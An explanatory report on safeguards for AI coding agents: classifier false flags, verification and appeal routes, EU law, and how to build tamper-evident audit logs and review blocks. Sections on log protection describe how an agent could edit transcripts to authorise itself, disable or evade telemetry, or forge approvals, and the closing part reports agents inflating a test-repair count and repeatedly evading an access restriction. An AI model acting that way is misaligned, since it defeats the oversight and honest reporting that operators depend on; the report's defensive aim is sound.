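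GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a level that requires extra safeguards under the company's risk framework. An early version of OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. The developer with the login page would still get an answer, but it might be worse.

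Codex's command-line program shows a notice when this happens. At that time, OpenAI ran the checks on whole accounts, so a flag could also affect a developer's unrelated work. In most cases, it planned to check individual requests instead.

OpenAI has since added other measures. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an extra check can delay or withhold a response, and that a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the rules. The model may also refuse a request regardless of the classifiers' output.

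OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for a company that builds products on its models if suspicious traffic passes a threshold. Requests then fail with the error code `cyber_policy`. If the company gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access because of one person's requests.

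Anthropic's system works similarly. When its classifiers flag a request, such as one to write an exploit, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may fall back to the older Opus 4.8. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the developer never typed can trigger a fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. For example, an old exploit in a project's test folder might trigger one.

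Claude displays a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the older model until the developer switches back, and the original request can trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation. Developers can turn off automatic switching so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

The notice matters because users can't contest a decision they don't know about. Anthropic originally hid the Fable 5 safeguards that concerned the development of advanced language models. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reports that, after criticism, the company announced that fallbacks triggered by these safeguards would be visible too.

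### Complaints about false flags

Vaughan counts at least ten complaints about false flags that Codex users filed on its public issue tracker between April and July 2026. The flagged work included routine server administration, maintenance of a local repository and authorised defensive security work. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) adds examples such as checking how a project stores its passwords and assessing a known vulnerability in a library.

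Claude Code users have made similar complaints. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026) reports that users were flagged for installing software on hardware devices, running ordinary audit commands and strengthening the security of their own programs. Some users also complained that a session stayed blocked after the first flag.

These complaints don't show how often the classifiers are wrong. Users whose requests go through have no reason to file an issue, and outsiders can't check whether each flag was mistaken. Vaughan argues that the Codex classifier reacts to words such as "token" and "payload" and becomes more likely to raise a flag as they accumulate, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't confirm this.

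Neither vendor gives a false-positive rate for its cyber classifiers in its guidance to users. However, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest. As of September 2026, these were biology, the development of advanced language models, and attempts to extract a model's reasoning. Cybersecurity wasn't among them, so Anthropic's cyber classifiers presumably flag legitimate requests more often than its classifiers for those three categories.

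A paying Codex user reported that false flags were blocking normal use of the account and that verification for OpenAI's Trusted Access programme was also blocked. If the report is accurate, the user couldn't use the process that OpenAI recommends to people in this position. A single complaint doesn't show how common the problem is or what caused it.

OpenAI has acknowledged a different verification failure. After correcting a technical issue, it removed access from some individual accounts it had already approved. It apologised and told those users to reapply under its current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

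### Proving in advance that the work is legitimate

OpenAI and Anthropic both relax some safeguards for security professionals who prove who they are and what they do. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now has two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October.

| | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
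|---|---|---|
| **Who can apply** | Adults and organisations for Blue; only organisations for Red | Individuals and organisations for Defense Access; only organisations for Red Team Access and Specialized Access |
| **Evidence** | Individuals: a paid plan, extra account security, a physical security key and an identity check. Organisations: details of their security work and abilities | An identity or business check and a description of the work; proof of experience and security controls for the higher tiers |
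| **After approval** | Fewer refusals on some models; Red adds specialised cyber models | Fewer blocks on recent Claude models, depending on the tier |
| **Stated response time** | None | A target of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access (currently longer); none for Specialized Access |

An individual applying to OpenAI first has to secure their account, which disables password sign-in and requires a physical key that can't be copied to another device. This is presumably because an account with fewer refusals would be valuable to an attacker who stole it. The applicant then verifies their identity, though OpenAI warns that completing these steps doesn't guarantee approval. If the account later stops meeting the security requirements, the user can lose access and may have to reapply.

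Anthropic requires much more from applicants for higher tiers. An in-house testing team applying for Red Team Access must document its company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide professional certifications, public evidence of its work or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, which covers tests of systems such as power grids.

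For the developer with the login page, different parts of the task fall under different tiers. Defense Access covers validating vulnerabilities and Daybreak Blue covers validating patches, but both vendors reserve developing exploits for a higher tier. A freelance developer can't apply for the higher tier at either company, even to test their own website. They could still ask the agent to review the fix or write ordinary tests for it.

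Approval often doesn't take effect until someone switches access on. In the Codex app, Daybreak is off by default, and a company's administrator must first give the developer access. Under OpenAI's current guidance, standard safeguards also remain on GPT-6 Astra for most Blue users. At Anthropic, access turns on automatically for individual and Team plans, but administrators of larger organisations have to assign it. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse, which may be a problem for a company that has promised its clients not to allow this.

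Some applicants get a decision quickly. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. This was a single case under an earlier version of the programme, and three hours is still a long time for someone dealing with a break-in.

### Feedback, verification and appeal

Feedback helps the vendor improve its classifiers but doesn't change the decision that prompted it. Examples include clicking thumbs-down on a ChatGPT response, using Claude's "Send feedback" option and running Codex's `/feedback` command. Verification changes how the vendor treats later requests but doesn't establish whether an earlier block was wrong.

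In an appeal, a user asks the vendor to reconsider a particular decision. To be useful, an appeal needs a reason for the decision that the user can answer, a reviewer who can reverse it, a deadline, and a remedy if the user is right. A user who gets no reason has to guess what to dispute, and without a deadline, the remedy may come too late.

| Route | Reason | Reviewer who can reverse the decision | Deadline for a reply | Remedy |
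|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Support, after a mistaken block | A safety message | Not clear | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI: appeal to restore API access | An error code | Implied | None stated, though the restriction lasts seven days | Earlier access |
| OpenAI: failed identity verification | No details of the checks | No; Support can't override the result | None stated | Sometimes another attempt |
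| OpenAI: appeal against a suspension or closure | In the notice | Yes | None stated | Restored access, not guaranteed |
| Anthropic: false-positive form for verified users | Not clear | A team reviews the specific block | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic: refused verification | Not promised | A new application after seven days | The target for that tier | Access, if the new application succeeds |
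| Anthropic: appeal against a ban | Only general grounds published | Yes | None stated; replies are slower than normal | A restored account |

None of these routes meets all four requirements. Appeals against account decisions come closest, because both vendors describe a review that can restore the account. OpenAI says its email notice gives the reason for a suspension or closure and includes a link to appeal. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that their notice had no such link and only suggested contacting the help centre. OpenAI now offers a separate form for people who can't find the email about a closed account.

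Banned Claude users can log in to reach an appeal form, and members of a suspended organisation can request a review. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* does not promise a specific reason or a reply by a certain date.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). About 11% of appeals therefore succeeded, up from the roughly 3.3% that *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* reports for the previous half-year.

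These figures cover bans for every reason, including opening an account in an unsupported country, and Anthropic doesn't report cybersecurity bans separately. They also don't show how many bans were wrong, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and people with a good case were probably more likely to appeal.

Users have fewer ways to appeal a single block. The most promising is Anthropic's form, which is open only to users who have already passed verification. In an email of 2 September that Fintable (2026) published, Anthropic's Safeguards Team promised to review the specific block if the user had been approved for the work. It didn't promise to lift a mistaken block or to reply by a certain date.

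Without a deadline for a reply, an appeal against a temporary restriction can be pointless, because the restriction may end before the reply arrives. For example, OpenAI invites API customers to contact Support if they need access back before a seven-day restriction ends, but a reply that takes longer than seven days doesn't help them.

The risk of helping an attacker may justify withholding details of what triggered a flag, but it doesn't justify leaving out a deadline, which reveals nothing about how the classifiers work.

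### What EU law requires

The European Union already requires some online services to give reasons for restricting users and to handle complaints. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies when a provider restricts a user's content or account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The provider must tell the user the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision.

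Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, through the provider's own system. The provider must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*), but "timely" sets no fixed number of days. If a complaint shows that the original decision was unfounded, the provider must reverse it. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which can't be left to automation alone.

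The two articles cover different services, as the table of contents published by EMR (2022) shows. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. Article 20 applies only to online platforms, which are hosting services, such as social networks, that also spread users' information to the public. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from Article 20.

A coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code almost certainly isn't an online platform, because it works on a developer's files without publishing them as part of the service. Article 20 therefore doesn't cover it. Whether Article 17 applies is less clear, because a vendor that stores a developer's conversations or repositories on its servers might count as a hosting service, and suspending an account is one of the restrictions the article lists. Passing one request to a weaker model fits that list much less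 well.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings stricter obligations that OpenAI must meet by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. But the designation doesn't make ChatGPT an online platform under Article 20, and it doesn't cover Codex. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation's effects to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

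Anthropic accepts that the EU Digital Services Act covers "some aspects" of its Claude.ai service. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes blocking web addresses in search and taking action against accounts, but doesn't mention Claude Code. A regulator could read the law differently. Until one does, developers in the EU who lose access to a coding agent could try to rely on Article 17 for an explanation, but they mostly depend on whatever appeal the vendor offers for a review.

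## What an audit log of blocked actions records and how it is protected

Whoever has to judge a disputed block, or an override that went wrong, needs to know what happened. By then, weeks may have passed and the developer may remember little of it. An audit log is a lasting record of proposed actions and decisions that someone else can check later. For each action, that person needs to find out:

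- what exactly the agent proposed
- whose instruction it was working on
- what the reviewer had in front of it
- which rule applied, and in which version
- what the reviewer decided
- who overrode the decision, if anyone did
- what ran afterwards

Suppose an agent that has been told to "clean up old branches" tries to delete the branch "old-login" from the server. Auto mode blocks the command, and the developer then names the branch and asks for the deletion again. Two records could cover this:

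| | Record 4127, 14:02:10 | Record 4131, 14:05:41 |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposed action** | `git push origin --delete old-login` | The same command |
| **Instruction** | d.ruiz: "clean up old branches" | d.ruiz: "delete old-login on the server" |
| **Reviewer's input** | Stored copy A: one message, no command output | Stored copy B: the same, plus the new message |
| **Rule and version** | Git Destructive; rule list of 3 November; program version and reviewing model | The same |
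| **Decision** | Blocked: the request named neither the operation nor its target | Allowed: the request names both |
| **Override** | None | By d.ruiz, in a message; refers to record 4127 |
| **Result** | Did not run | Ran without error; old-login pointed to commit 9f2c41e |

The override gets its own record, which refers to the block. If the program edited record 4127 instead, nobody could later count how often developers override that rule. Git can recreate a deleted branch from the commit in the last row, as long as someone still has a copy of that commit.

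The version matters because the rules change often. OpenAI withdrew its faulty reviewer prompt after four days in July 2026, but developers install updates at different times, so a company can't tell from the date of a block which prompt produced it. If the company had logged the version, it could find the affected blocks and recheck them.

It can be hard to tell whose instruction the agent was following. In a shared Slack channel, Claude works under one identity for the whole organisation, and Anthropic warns companies not to rely on the user fields to identify who made a request.

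### Why the log needs allowed actions too

A log of only blocked actions omits the dangerous actions that the reviewer mistakenly allowed. If 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, then at Anthropic's March 2026 error rates the reviewer blocks 83 of them, misses 17, and blocks 400 legitimate actions. The log of blocked actions would hold 483 records. A log of all actions would include the 17 misses, but they would be scattered among the 99,517 allowed actions, at a rate of about one in 5,900.

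Someone who read allowed actions at random would therefore find very few misses. Misses are easier to find if the log records the verdict of each review stage. At the same error rates, the slower second stage would clear about 8,100 actions that the fast filter had flagged, and about 10 of the 17 misses would be among them. That is about one miss per 800 actions, so checking these actions first would find misses about seven times as fast as reading at random. The estimate of 10 is rough because it rests on a test with only 52 dangerous actions.

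The log should also record actions that no reviewer checked. Most Codex actions, for example, stay inside the sandbox and never reach Auto-review. If one of them deleted a week of uncommitted work, a log of only the reviewer's decisions would not include the deletion.

The drawback of a full log is its size. In the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published, Auto-review blocked 7 of 10,000 actions, so a log of every action would be about 1,400 times as long as a list of blocks. It would also hold far more of the developers' code and conversations.

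### What Codex keeps

The list of ten recent denials in Codex is meant for retrying actions, not auditing them, and an eleventh denial presumably removes the oldest from the list.

The transcripts of the reviewer's own sessions are much more useful, because they are the closest available record of what the reviewer saw. Codex stores them on the developer's machine in `~/.codex/sessions`, and OpenAI suggests asking Codex to analyse them before changing the policy or permissions. But a security team can't depend on them, because they may be lost if the developer loses the laptop.

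OpenAI offers two sources of organisation-wide activity records. Codex can export events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending a program's activity data to a server. These events cover the developer's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of connected services, and each connection the network proxy allows or refuses. Enterprise and education customers can also get activity logs from OpenAI's Compliance Platform.

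In a May 2026 post, OpenAI describes how it uses these logs with its own employees' agents. The company requires employees to sign in through its ChatGPT workspace, which ensures that their Codex activity reaches the compliance logs. Activity under a personal account would presumably not be logged there. The post's sample configuration also exports the text of prompts.

When security software on an employee's computer reports unusual activity, such as an unexpected process, an AI triage agent reads the Codex logs for the original request, the approval decisions, the results and any network block. It passes its analysis to the security team, which separates expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from cases that should be escalated.

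OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, and where its settings need tuning. The post gives no figures on this and no example of an investigation, so it is evidence of what OpenAI records but not of how useful the records are.

### What Claude Code keeps

Claude Code writes a transcript of each session to the developer's machine. Anthropic treats the transcript format as internal and changes it between versions, which makes the files harder for a company to process.

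The `PermissionDenied` hook, described in Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, is a more dependable source. It runs a company's script whenever auto mode denies an action. The script receives the exact input of the blocked call, the reason for the denial, identifiers for the call and the session, the working folder, the permission mode and the path of the transcript. In Anthropic's example, the reason is "[Irreversible Local Destruction]", and the input contains the command `rm -rf /tmp/build` and the agent's description of it, "Clean build directory", so someone reading the record can compare the two.

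The hook also runs for denials without a verdict, some of which are missing from the list of recent denials on screen.

The script still doesn't receive the developer's request or the version of the rules. Someone has to look up the request in the transcript. A company could record the version by saving the output of `claude auto-mode config` when a session starts and whenever a settings file changes, since Claude Code has hooks for both.

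`PermissionDenied` covers only auto mode's denials. To record everything else, a company needs other hooks:

| What happens to the action | Hooks that run |
|---|---|
| Auto mode blocks it | `PreToolUse`, `PermissionDenied` |
| A fixed deny rule blocks it | `PreToolUse` |
| The developer refuses it at a prompt | `PreToolUse`, `PermissionRequest` |
| It runs and succeeds | `PreToolUse`, `PostToolUse` |
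| It runs and fails | `PreToolUse`, `PostToolUseFailure` |
| The developer cancels it with Esc while it runs | `PreToolUse` |

As the last row shows, neither hook that reports results runs when the developer cancels a command halfway, even though the command may already have deleted some files. A company that logs only results would miss that command, so `PreToolUse` is the safest basis for a full log.

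Claude Code can also export telemetry for a whole organisation. Anthropic divides it into metrics (such as the number of sessions), log events for each prompt and tool result, and traces that link a prompt to everything it led to. Every event includes an identifier for the prompt that triggered it, so an investigator can collect all the actions that followed from a prompt such as "clean up old branches".

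One event, `tool_decision`, records the verdict on an action and its source. The source is "user_temporary" if the developer clicked "yes" once, "user_permanent" if they chose "don't ask again", and "hook" if a hook decided. Most other decisions made without a prompt are marked "config". This value covers allow rules, deny rules, company policy, the current permission mode and permission prompts that failed, and Anthropic notes that the event doesn't indicate which of them applied. The reviewer's decisions presumably fall under "config" too, because no other value fits them. If so, an investigator can't tell from this event whether a model reviewed a command or a careless allow rule permitted it.

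By default, the event also leaves out the command. It shows, for example, that a shell command was rejected at 14:02, but not which one, unless the company turns on detailed logging. Even then, the general record of a tool's input cuts off any single value longer than 512 characters. If an agent writes and runs a 200-line script, most of the script will be missing from that record.

Unlike a list of blocks, telemetry can capture changes in permission mode. Whenever the mode changes, Claude Code can send an event with the old mode, the new mode and often the cause of the change. A company could use these events to check whether developers switch to less protected modes soon after a block, which would provide the missing evidence on how false blocks affect trust.

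### Keeping the log beyond the agent's reach

The report an agent usually writes at the end of its work can't replace a log. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) had Claude Code agents do ten small programming tasks in 64 runs. All the runs passed hidden tests, and none changed a file outside its task. With an ordinary request, only 7% of the reports listed the commands the agent had run, compared with 70% when the instructions required such a list.

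In one report, the agent also claimed to have repaired four failing tests when only two had been failing. The three reviewers were all models from the same family as the agents, and two of them noticed the error. The tasks were simple and nothing went wrong, so the agents had little to hide. An agent that had just deleted the wrong folder might report less accurately. The program that runs the commands already has the full list, so it makes sense to take the record from there.

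An audit log kept on the same machine as the agent is at risk, because the agent usually has the same access to files as the developer. Since version 2.1.205, Claude Code's auto mode has by default blocked the agent from writing to session transcripts, either directly or through a shell command. The rule also covers the extra lines that Claude Code adds to each transcript entry for its own checks. The agent can still read transcripts.

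The rule protects the reviewer's decisions as well as the history. The reviewer infers permission from the developer's messages, so an agent that could insert a message into a transcript might authorise its own next action when the session resumes.

But the reviewer that enforces this rule misses some dangerous actions. The rule also has no effect in bypass mode and doesn't restrict the developer. Codex's default sandbox protects its transcripts more firmly, because they are outside the project folder and a write there would need approval. Full Access removes that protection.

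A company should therefore send each record to another server as soon as the record is created. The developer's machine needs permission to add records there, but not to change or delete them. Claude Code does not pass its OpenTelemetry settings to the commands it runs, which keeps the log server's password out of their environment.

An agent or developer could also stop the records from leaving the machine. According to Anthropic, a project's settings files can turn off a type of Claude Code telemetry, though they can't turn telemetry on or redirect it. A downloaded project could therefore stop the log from being exported unless the company has fixed that setting centrally. When administrators set the log server's address, Claude Code removes any competing address a developer has set, but the developer can still turn off the export unless administrators lock that setting separately.

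Central settings also apply to every Claude Code session on the machine, including any that the agent starts itself. If a developer has configured telemetry only in their terminal, a second session that the agent starts from a shell command won't inherit the configuration and would presumably run unlogged. Cloud sessions need their own configuration, because a settings file on a laptop doesn't reach them.

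### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Once the records are on another server, its administrators could alter them, for example to hide an override that destroyed a database. Cryptography can make such changes detectable but can't prevent them.

The basic tool is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 256 bits called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but even a small change to the text gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

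In a hash chain, each hash depends on the record and on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

The procedure is short:

1. The server starts from an agreed value, h(0).
2. It combines h(0) with record 1 and hashes the result to get h(1).
3. It combines h(1) with record 2 to get h(2), and so on for every new record.
4. Every few minutes, it sends the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as the company's auditors.

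Suppose an administrator removes the override from record 4131. When an auditor recomputes the chain, h(4131) changes. Each hash is part of the input to the next, so h(4132) and every later hash change too, and the result no longer matches the hash the auditors saved.

The fourth step is essential because without it, the administrator could change record 4131 and recompute all the later hashes, leaving a consistent chain. The administrator can still rewrite anything newer than the last saved hash undetected, which is at most five minutes of records if the server sends a hash every five minutes.

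But a chain is slow to check. To show that record 4131 belongs to a log of a million records, the company would have to hand over the 995,869 records that follow it, which contain other people's commands.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing in pairs. With eight records, the server hashes each record, then combines the eight hashes into four, the four into two, and the two into one root. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the server supplies the record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with each supplied hash in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root they saved earlier.

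The number of hashes needed to prove that a record is in the log grows by one each time the log doubles in size. For a log of a million records, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A developer who contests a block could use the proof to check that the company's record of it is in the log without seeing anything that colleagues did.

Crosby and Wallach (2009) developed this idea for logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They assumed that the party keeping the log might be dishonest, and that auditors would challenge it to prove that a given record is still there and that today's log contains everything yesterday's did. For a log of 80 million events, they estimated that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event was included, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes.

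Certificate Transparency uses the same structure on a large scale. Web browsers recognise a genuine site by its certificate, but a careless or hacked issuer can give an attacker a certificate for someone else's site. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Käsper, 2013) specifies public logs of certificates. Each log signs its root, and anyone can check that a newer root extends an older one.

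A dishonest log operator could still show different roots to different people. In the same way, a company could keep one history of its agents for its auditors and another for its customers, each internally consistent. Observers can detect this only by comparing the roots they received.

OpenTelemetry delivers records but doesn't secure them once they arrive, so a company that wants a hash chain or Merkle tree has to add it on the server that stores the records. A small team may only need to send the records to a storage service that blocks deletions. Cryptography is most useful when the company and the person checking the log don't trust each other.

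### What an unaltered log can't prove

A hash protects a record from the moment someone computes it. If the record never existed, every hash will still match.

Records can be lost by accident. Claude Code can run a company's script to get credentials for the log server, and Anthropic warns that if the script fails, the server receives nothing from the session until the script works again.

Numbering the records helps a company detect some missing ones. Claude Code counts its events from zero each time the program starts, so a company that receives events 57 and 59 but not 58 knows that one is missing. But events lost at the end leave no gap in the numbers. The count also restarts when a developer resumes a session, so the same session can contain two events with the same number.

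Comparing the log with an independent one is a stronger check. If the Git server lists twelve branch deletions under the agent's credentials and the audit log has only eleven, someone should investigate the missing entry. This only works for actions that leave a trace elsewhere, which reading a file of passwords may not do.

Certificate Transparency makes an unlogged certificate of little use to an attacker, because major browsers reject a certificate that doesn't come with a log's signed promise to include it. A company could apply the same principle to its most dangerous operations. For example, the production database would accept a deletion from an agent only with a signed receipt from the log server. Agents then couldn't perform these operations while the log server was down, which seems acceptable for deleting a database but not for running tests.

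The log can also contain records of events that never happened. OpenAI's sample configuration sends events to a collector on the developer's machine, and another sample in the same post lets Codex reach local addresses. A company that copied both would need the collector to check who sent each event. Otherwise, an agent could in principle send the collector an invented approval, and the hash chain would preserve it.

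The recorded reason has a similar weakness. The hashes can prove that "Git Destructive" was the reason stored at 14:02 and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the rule led the reviewer to its decision. Testing that means running the review again with the cited fact changed, which is possible only if the log holds the reviewer's input and the vendor still offers the same reviewing model.

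### Code, secrets and employees in the log

A complete log is dangerous to keep because it can hold a company's source code, passwords from commands, and customer data from command output. An attacker who couldn't reach the production database might find much of its contents in the log.

The log also records how people work. Claude Code's metrics separate the time a developer spends typing and reading from the time the agent spends working, and count how often the developer accepts or rejects its edits. A manager could use these figures to rank employees. Many developers in the survey by Salerno and colleagues wanted a lasting record of the agent's actions, but they may not have wanted a record of their own actions. A developer who expects the log to count against them has a reason to run an agent from a personal account, which would leave the company without a log.

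The safest way to protect sensitive material is not to collect it. Claude Code leaves most of it out unless an administrator or developer changes a setting:

| Setting | What it adds to the exported data |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The text of prompts and, unless another setting prevents it, the agent's replies |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Exact commands and other tool inputs, full error messages, and the names of custom tools |
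| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | In traces, the contents of files the agent reads and the output of its commands, up to 60 kilobytes by default |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Whole requests to the model and its responses, including the conversation |

To investigate a block, a company needs at least the first two, which supply the request and the command. The last two add much more private material and would rarely change a judgment of whether a block was right. The first also includes the replies, so a company that wants only the prompts has to switch the replies off separately.

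A password can reach the log server even if a company writes a hook that replaces it in a command's output before the agent reads it. Anthropic warns that telemetry captures the original output before the hook runs, so the company would have to remove the password again on the way to the log server.

By default, auto mode blocks the agent from printing a live password or access token into the transcript, which keeps those secrets out of the record. Anthropic also treats transcripts as sensitive and has the reviewer block any attempt to put their contents into a commit, a pull request or a public gist unless the developer has named both the source and the destination.

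An investigator sometimes needs to know that the same password appeared in two commands without learning the password itself. To allow this, the log server can replace each secret with a hash that also depends on a secret key. A plain hash wouldn't be safe, because anyone who reads the log could hash a list of common passwords and look for matches. Claude Code uses a simpler method for third-party plug-ins, replacing their names with hashes so that a company can count them without recording what they are.

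Removing a record from a hash chain invalidates every later value, so the usual way to allow deletion is to store the sensitive content separately and put only its hash in the chain. If the company deletes the content, the hash stays and the chain can still be verified. Someone could guess short content, such as a name, from its hash, so the server should add a long random value before hashing and delete that value along with the content. Crosby and Wallach designed their tree to allow deletions too, with a proof that the server removed only records that the agreed rules allowed it to remove.

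A company can keep different parts of a record for different periods. The time, rule, version and decision take up little space and reveal little, so they can be kept for years to compare one version of the reviewer with another. The prompts, commands and output are needed mainly while someone might still dispute or investigate the action, so a few months will often be enough unless the law requires longer.

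Developers should be able to read the records of their own sessions, because they are the most likely to notice mistakes. The security team needs access to the other records when it investigates, and the server should log which ones the team reads. Managers who only want to know how often the reviewer blocks pushes can use totals.

A model that reads the log also needs protection from instructions or false claims planted in it. If a malicious web page told the coding agent to upload a file, the log may contain the page's text, which an AI triage agent like OpenAI's would read. The attacker could have added a claim that the upload was a routine test to mislead the triage agent. OpenAI's triage agent only prepares an analysis for the security team, so the attacker would still have to deceive a person.

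## Who reviews automated blocks and who answers for them

A company can keep a complete log of its agents' actions and still not notice that a reviewer has blocked the same harmless upload every day for a month. The log makes someone accountable only if a person reads it, can change the policy, and has to answer for the result. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organisational chart doesn't prove human oversight of an AI system. It expects evidence of a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

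Responsibility for blocking a coding agent's actions is easily split among several people. The security team may read the log while a platform team controls the settings and a head of engineering answers to customers for lost data. A security analyst who finds a bad rule can then only file a request and wait. To avoid this, an organization can give each rule a named owner who must respond to such findings by a set date.

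### Sampling decisions and labelling them

Nobody can read every decision, so a review has to work from samples. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 reviewed actions a month, of which 100 are dangerous. At Anthropic's March error rates, the reviewer blocks 483 actions and misses 17 dangerous ones. A monthly review could go like this:

1. Someone draws a random sample of blocks, another of overrides, and another of allowed actions, including actions that no reviewer checked.
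2. Two people who didn't work in those sessions judge each action separately. They see the developer's request, the exact action and the policy in force, but not what the reviewer decided or whether the developer overrode it.
3. They compare their answers, and a third person settles the disagreements.
4. The owner of each rule decides what to change, and records the decision and a deadline.

Labellers shouldn't see the original decision, because people who know that a reviewer blocked something may look for reasons to agree. They should also judge separately whether the reviewer applied the policy correctly and whether the policy was right for that action. If a rule forbids every upload and the reviewer blocks a harmless one, the reviewer applied the policy correctly, so a better model wouldn't help. If two careful people often disagree about what a rule covers, a model will probably apply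 it inconsistently too.

Labelling a sample of 100 blocks would give a useful estimate of how many blocks are false. If the labellers found that 83 of the 100 had stopped legitimate actions, the share for all blocks would lie between about 74% and 89%, with 95% confidence. Applying the 83% to all 483 blocks would give a false-block rate of 0.4%.

A random sample of 300 allowed actions would have only about a 5% chance of including any of the 17 dangerous actions that were missed. Finding none would rule out a dangerous share above roughly 1% of allowed actions, but there could still be almost 1,000 dangerous actions among them.

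The company can measure misses better by preparing dangerous actions and giving them to the reviewer without running them, much as Apollo Research did with synthetic attacks. If the reviewer allowed 34 of 200, the miss rate would be 17%, with an uncertainty range of about 12% to 23%. This test covers only the dangers the testers thought of, so the random sample of allowed actions is still worth reading because it may contain a danger nobody expected.

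The time from the first wrong decision until the fix reaches the affected developers shows whether the review changes anything. The faulty Codex prompt of July 2026 was withdrawn four days after its release, but a developer who installed the fix a week late waited longer. The company should therefore track the slowest corrections as well as the typical one.

### What a high override rate means

OpenAI already monitors user overrides of Auto-review, according to Trębacz and colleagues. But as with the hospital drug alerts, the rate alone doesn't show whether a rule is bad or its users are careless. In this invented example, two rules have the same rate:

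| | Uploads to an internal server | Deletions of shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks in a month | 200 | 200 |
| Overrides | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Overrides sampled | 40 | 40 |
| Sampled overrides that labellers judge legitimate | 36 (90%) | 10 (25%) |
| Estimated harmful overrides in the month | 16 | 120 |

The samples are small but large enough to show that the rules differ in their share of legitimate overrides, which is probably between 77% and 96% for the uploads and between 14% and 40% for the deletions.

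The upload rule needs changing, most likely by listing the server as trusted. The owner should first review the four harmful overrides in the sample. If all four involved customer data, the exception should not cover it.

The deletion rule seems right, so the problem is how developers override it. They may be approving without reading, or the notice may have shown them the agent's description instead of the command. The labellers can check this if the log records what the developer saw. If a handful of people account for most of the harmful overrides, the company can talk to them. Otherwise, it would do better to require a second person's approval for these deletions.

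Reviewers should also check the 40 blocked uploads that nobody overrode. If 30 of them were legitimate, developers either gave up on those tasks or ran the commands themselves, and neither outcome would appear in the override rate.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI reviews its employees' coding agents on a much larger scale by having a model read the sessions first. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports OpenAI's own account of the system. The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the whole session, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and their output. It assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. People then investigate the cases it flags as suspicious.

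Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own red-teaming. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a team to investigate each one. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local setups. Out of 20 million sessions, 0.1% would still be 20,000. Those sessions could also be riskier than average, because unusual setups may lack other standard protections.

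The 30-minute delay also starts only when the session ends, so if an agent deleted a database in the first minute of a seven-hour session, people might not hear of it for seven and a half hours. OpenAI hopes that faster reviews will eventually allow checks before an action runs.

Most of the problems looked like overeagerness. Agents worked around restrictions to finish what the user had asked for, sometimes because the wording of the request encouraged it. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agents had goals beyond the task. After its review showed one agent repeatedly trying to evade an access restriction, OpenAI rewrote the instructions that had encouraged this. It then found that similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

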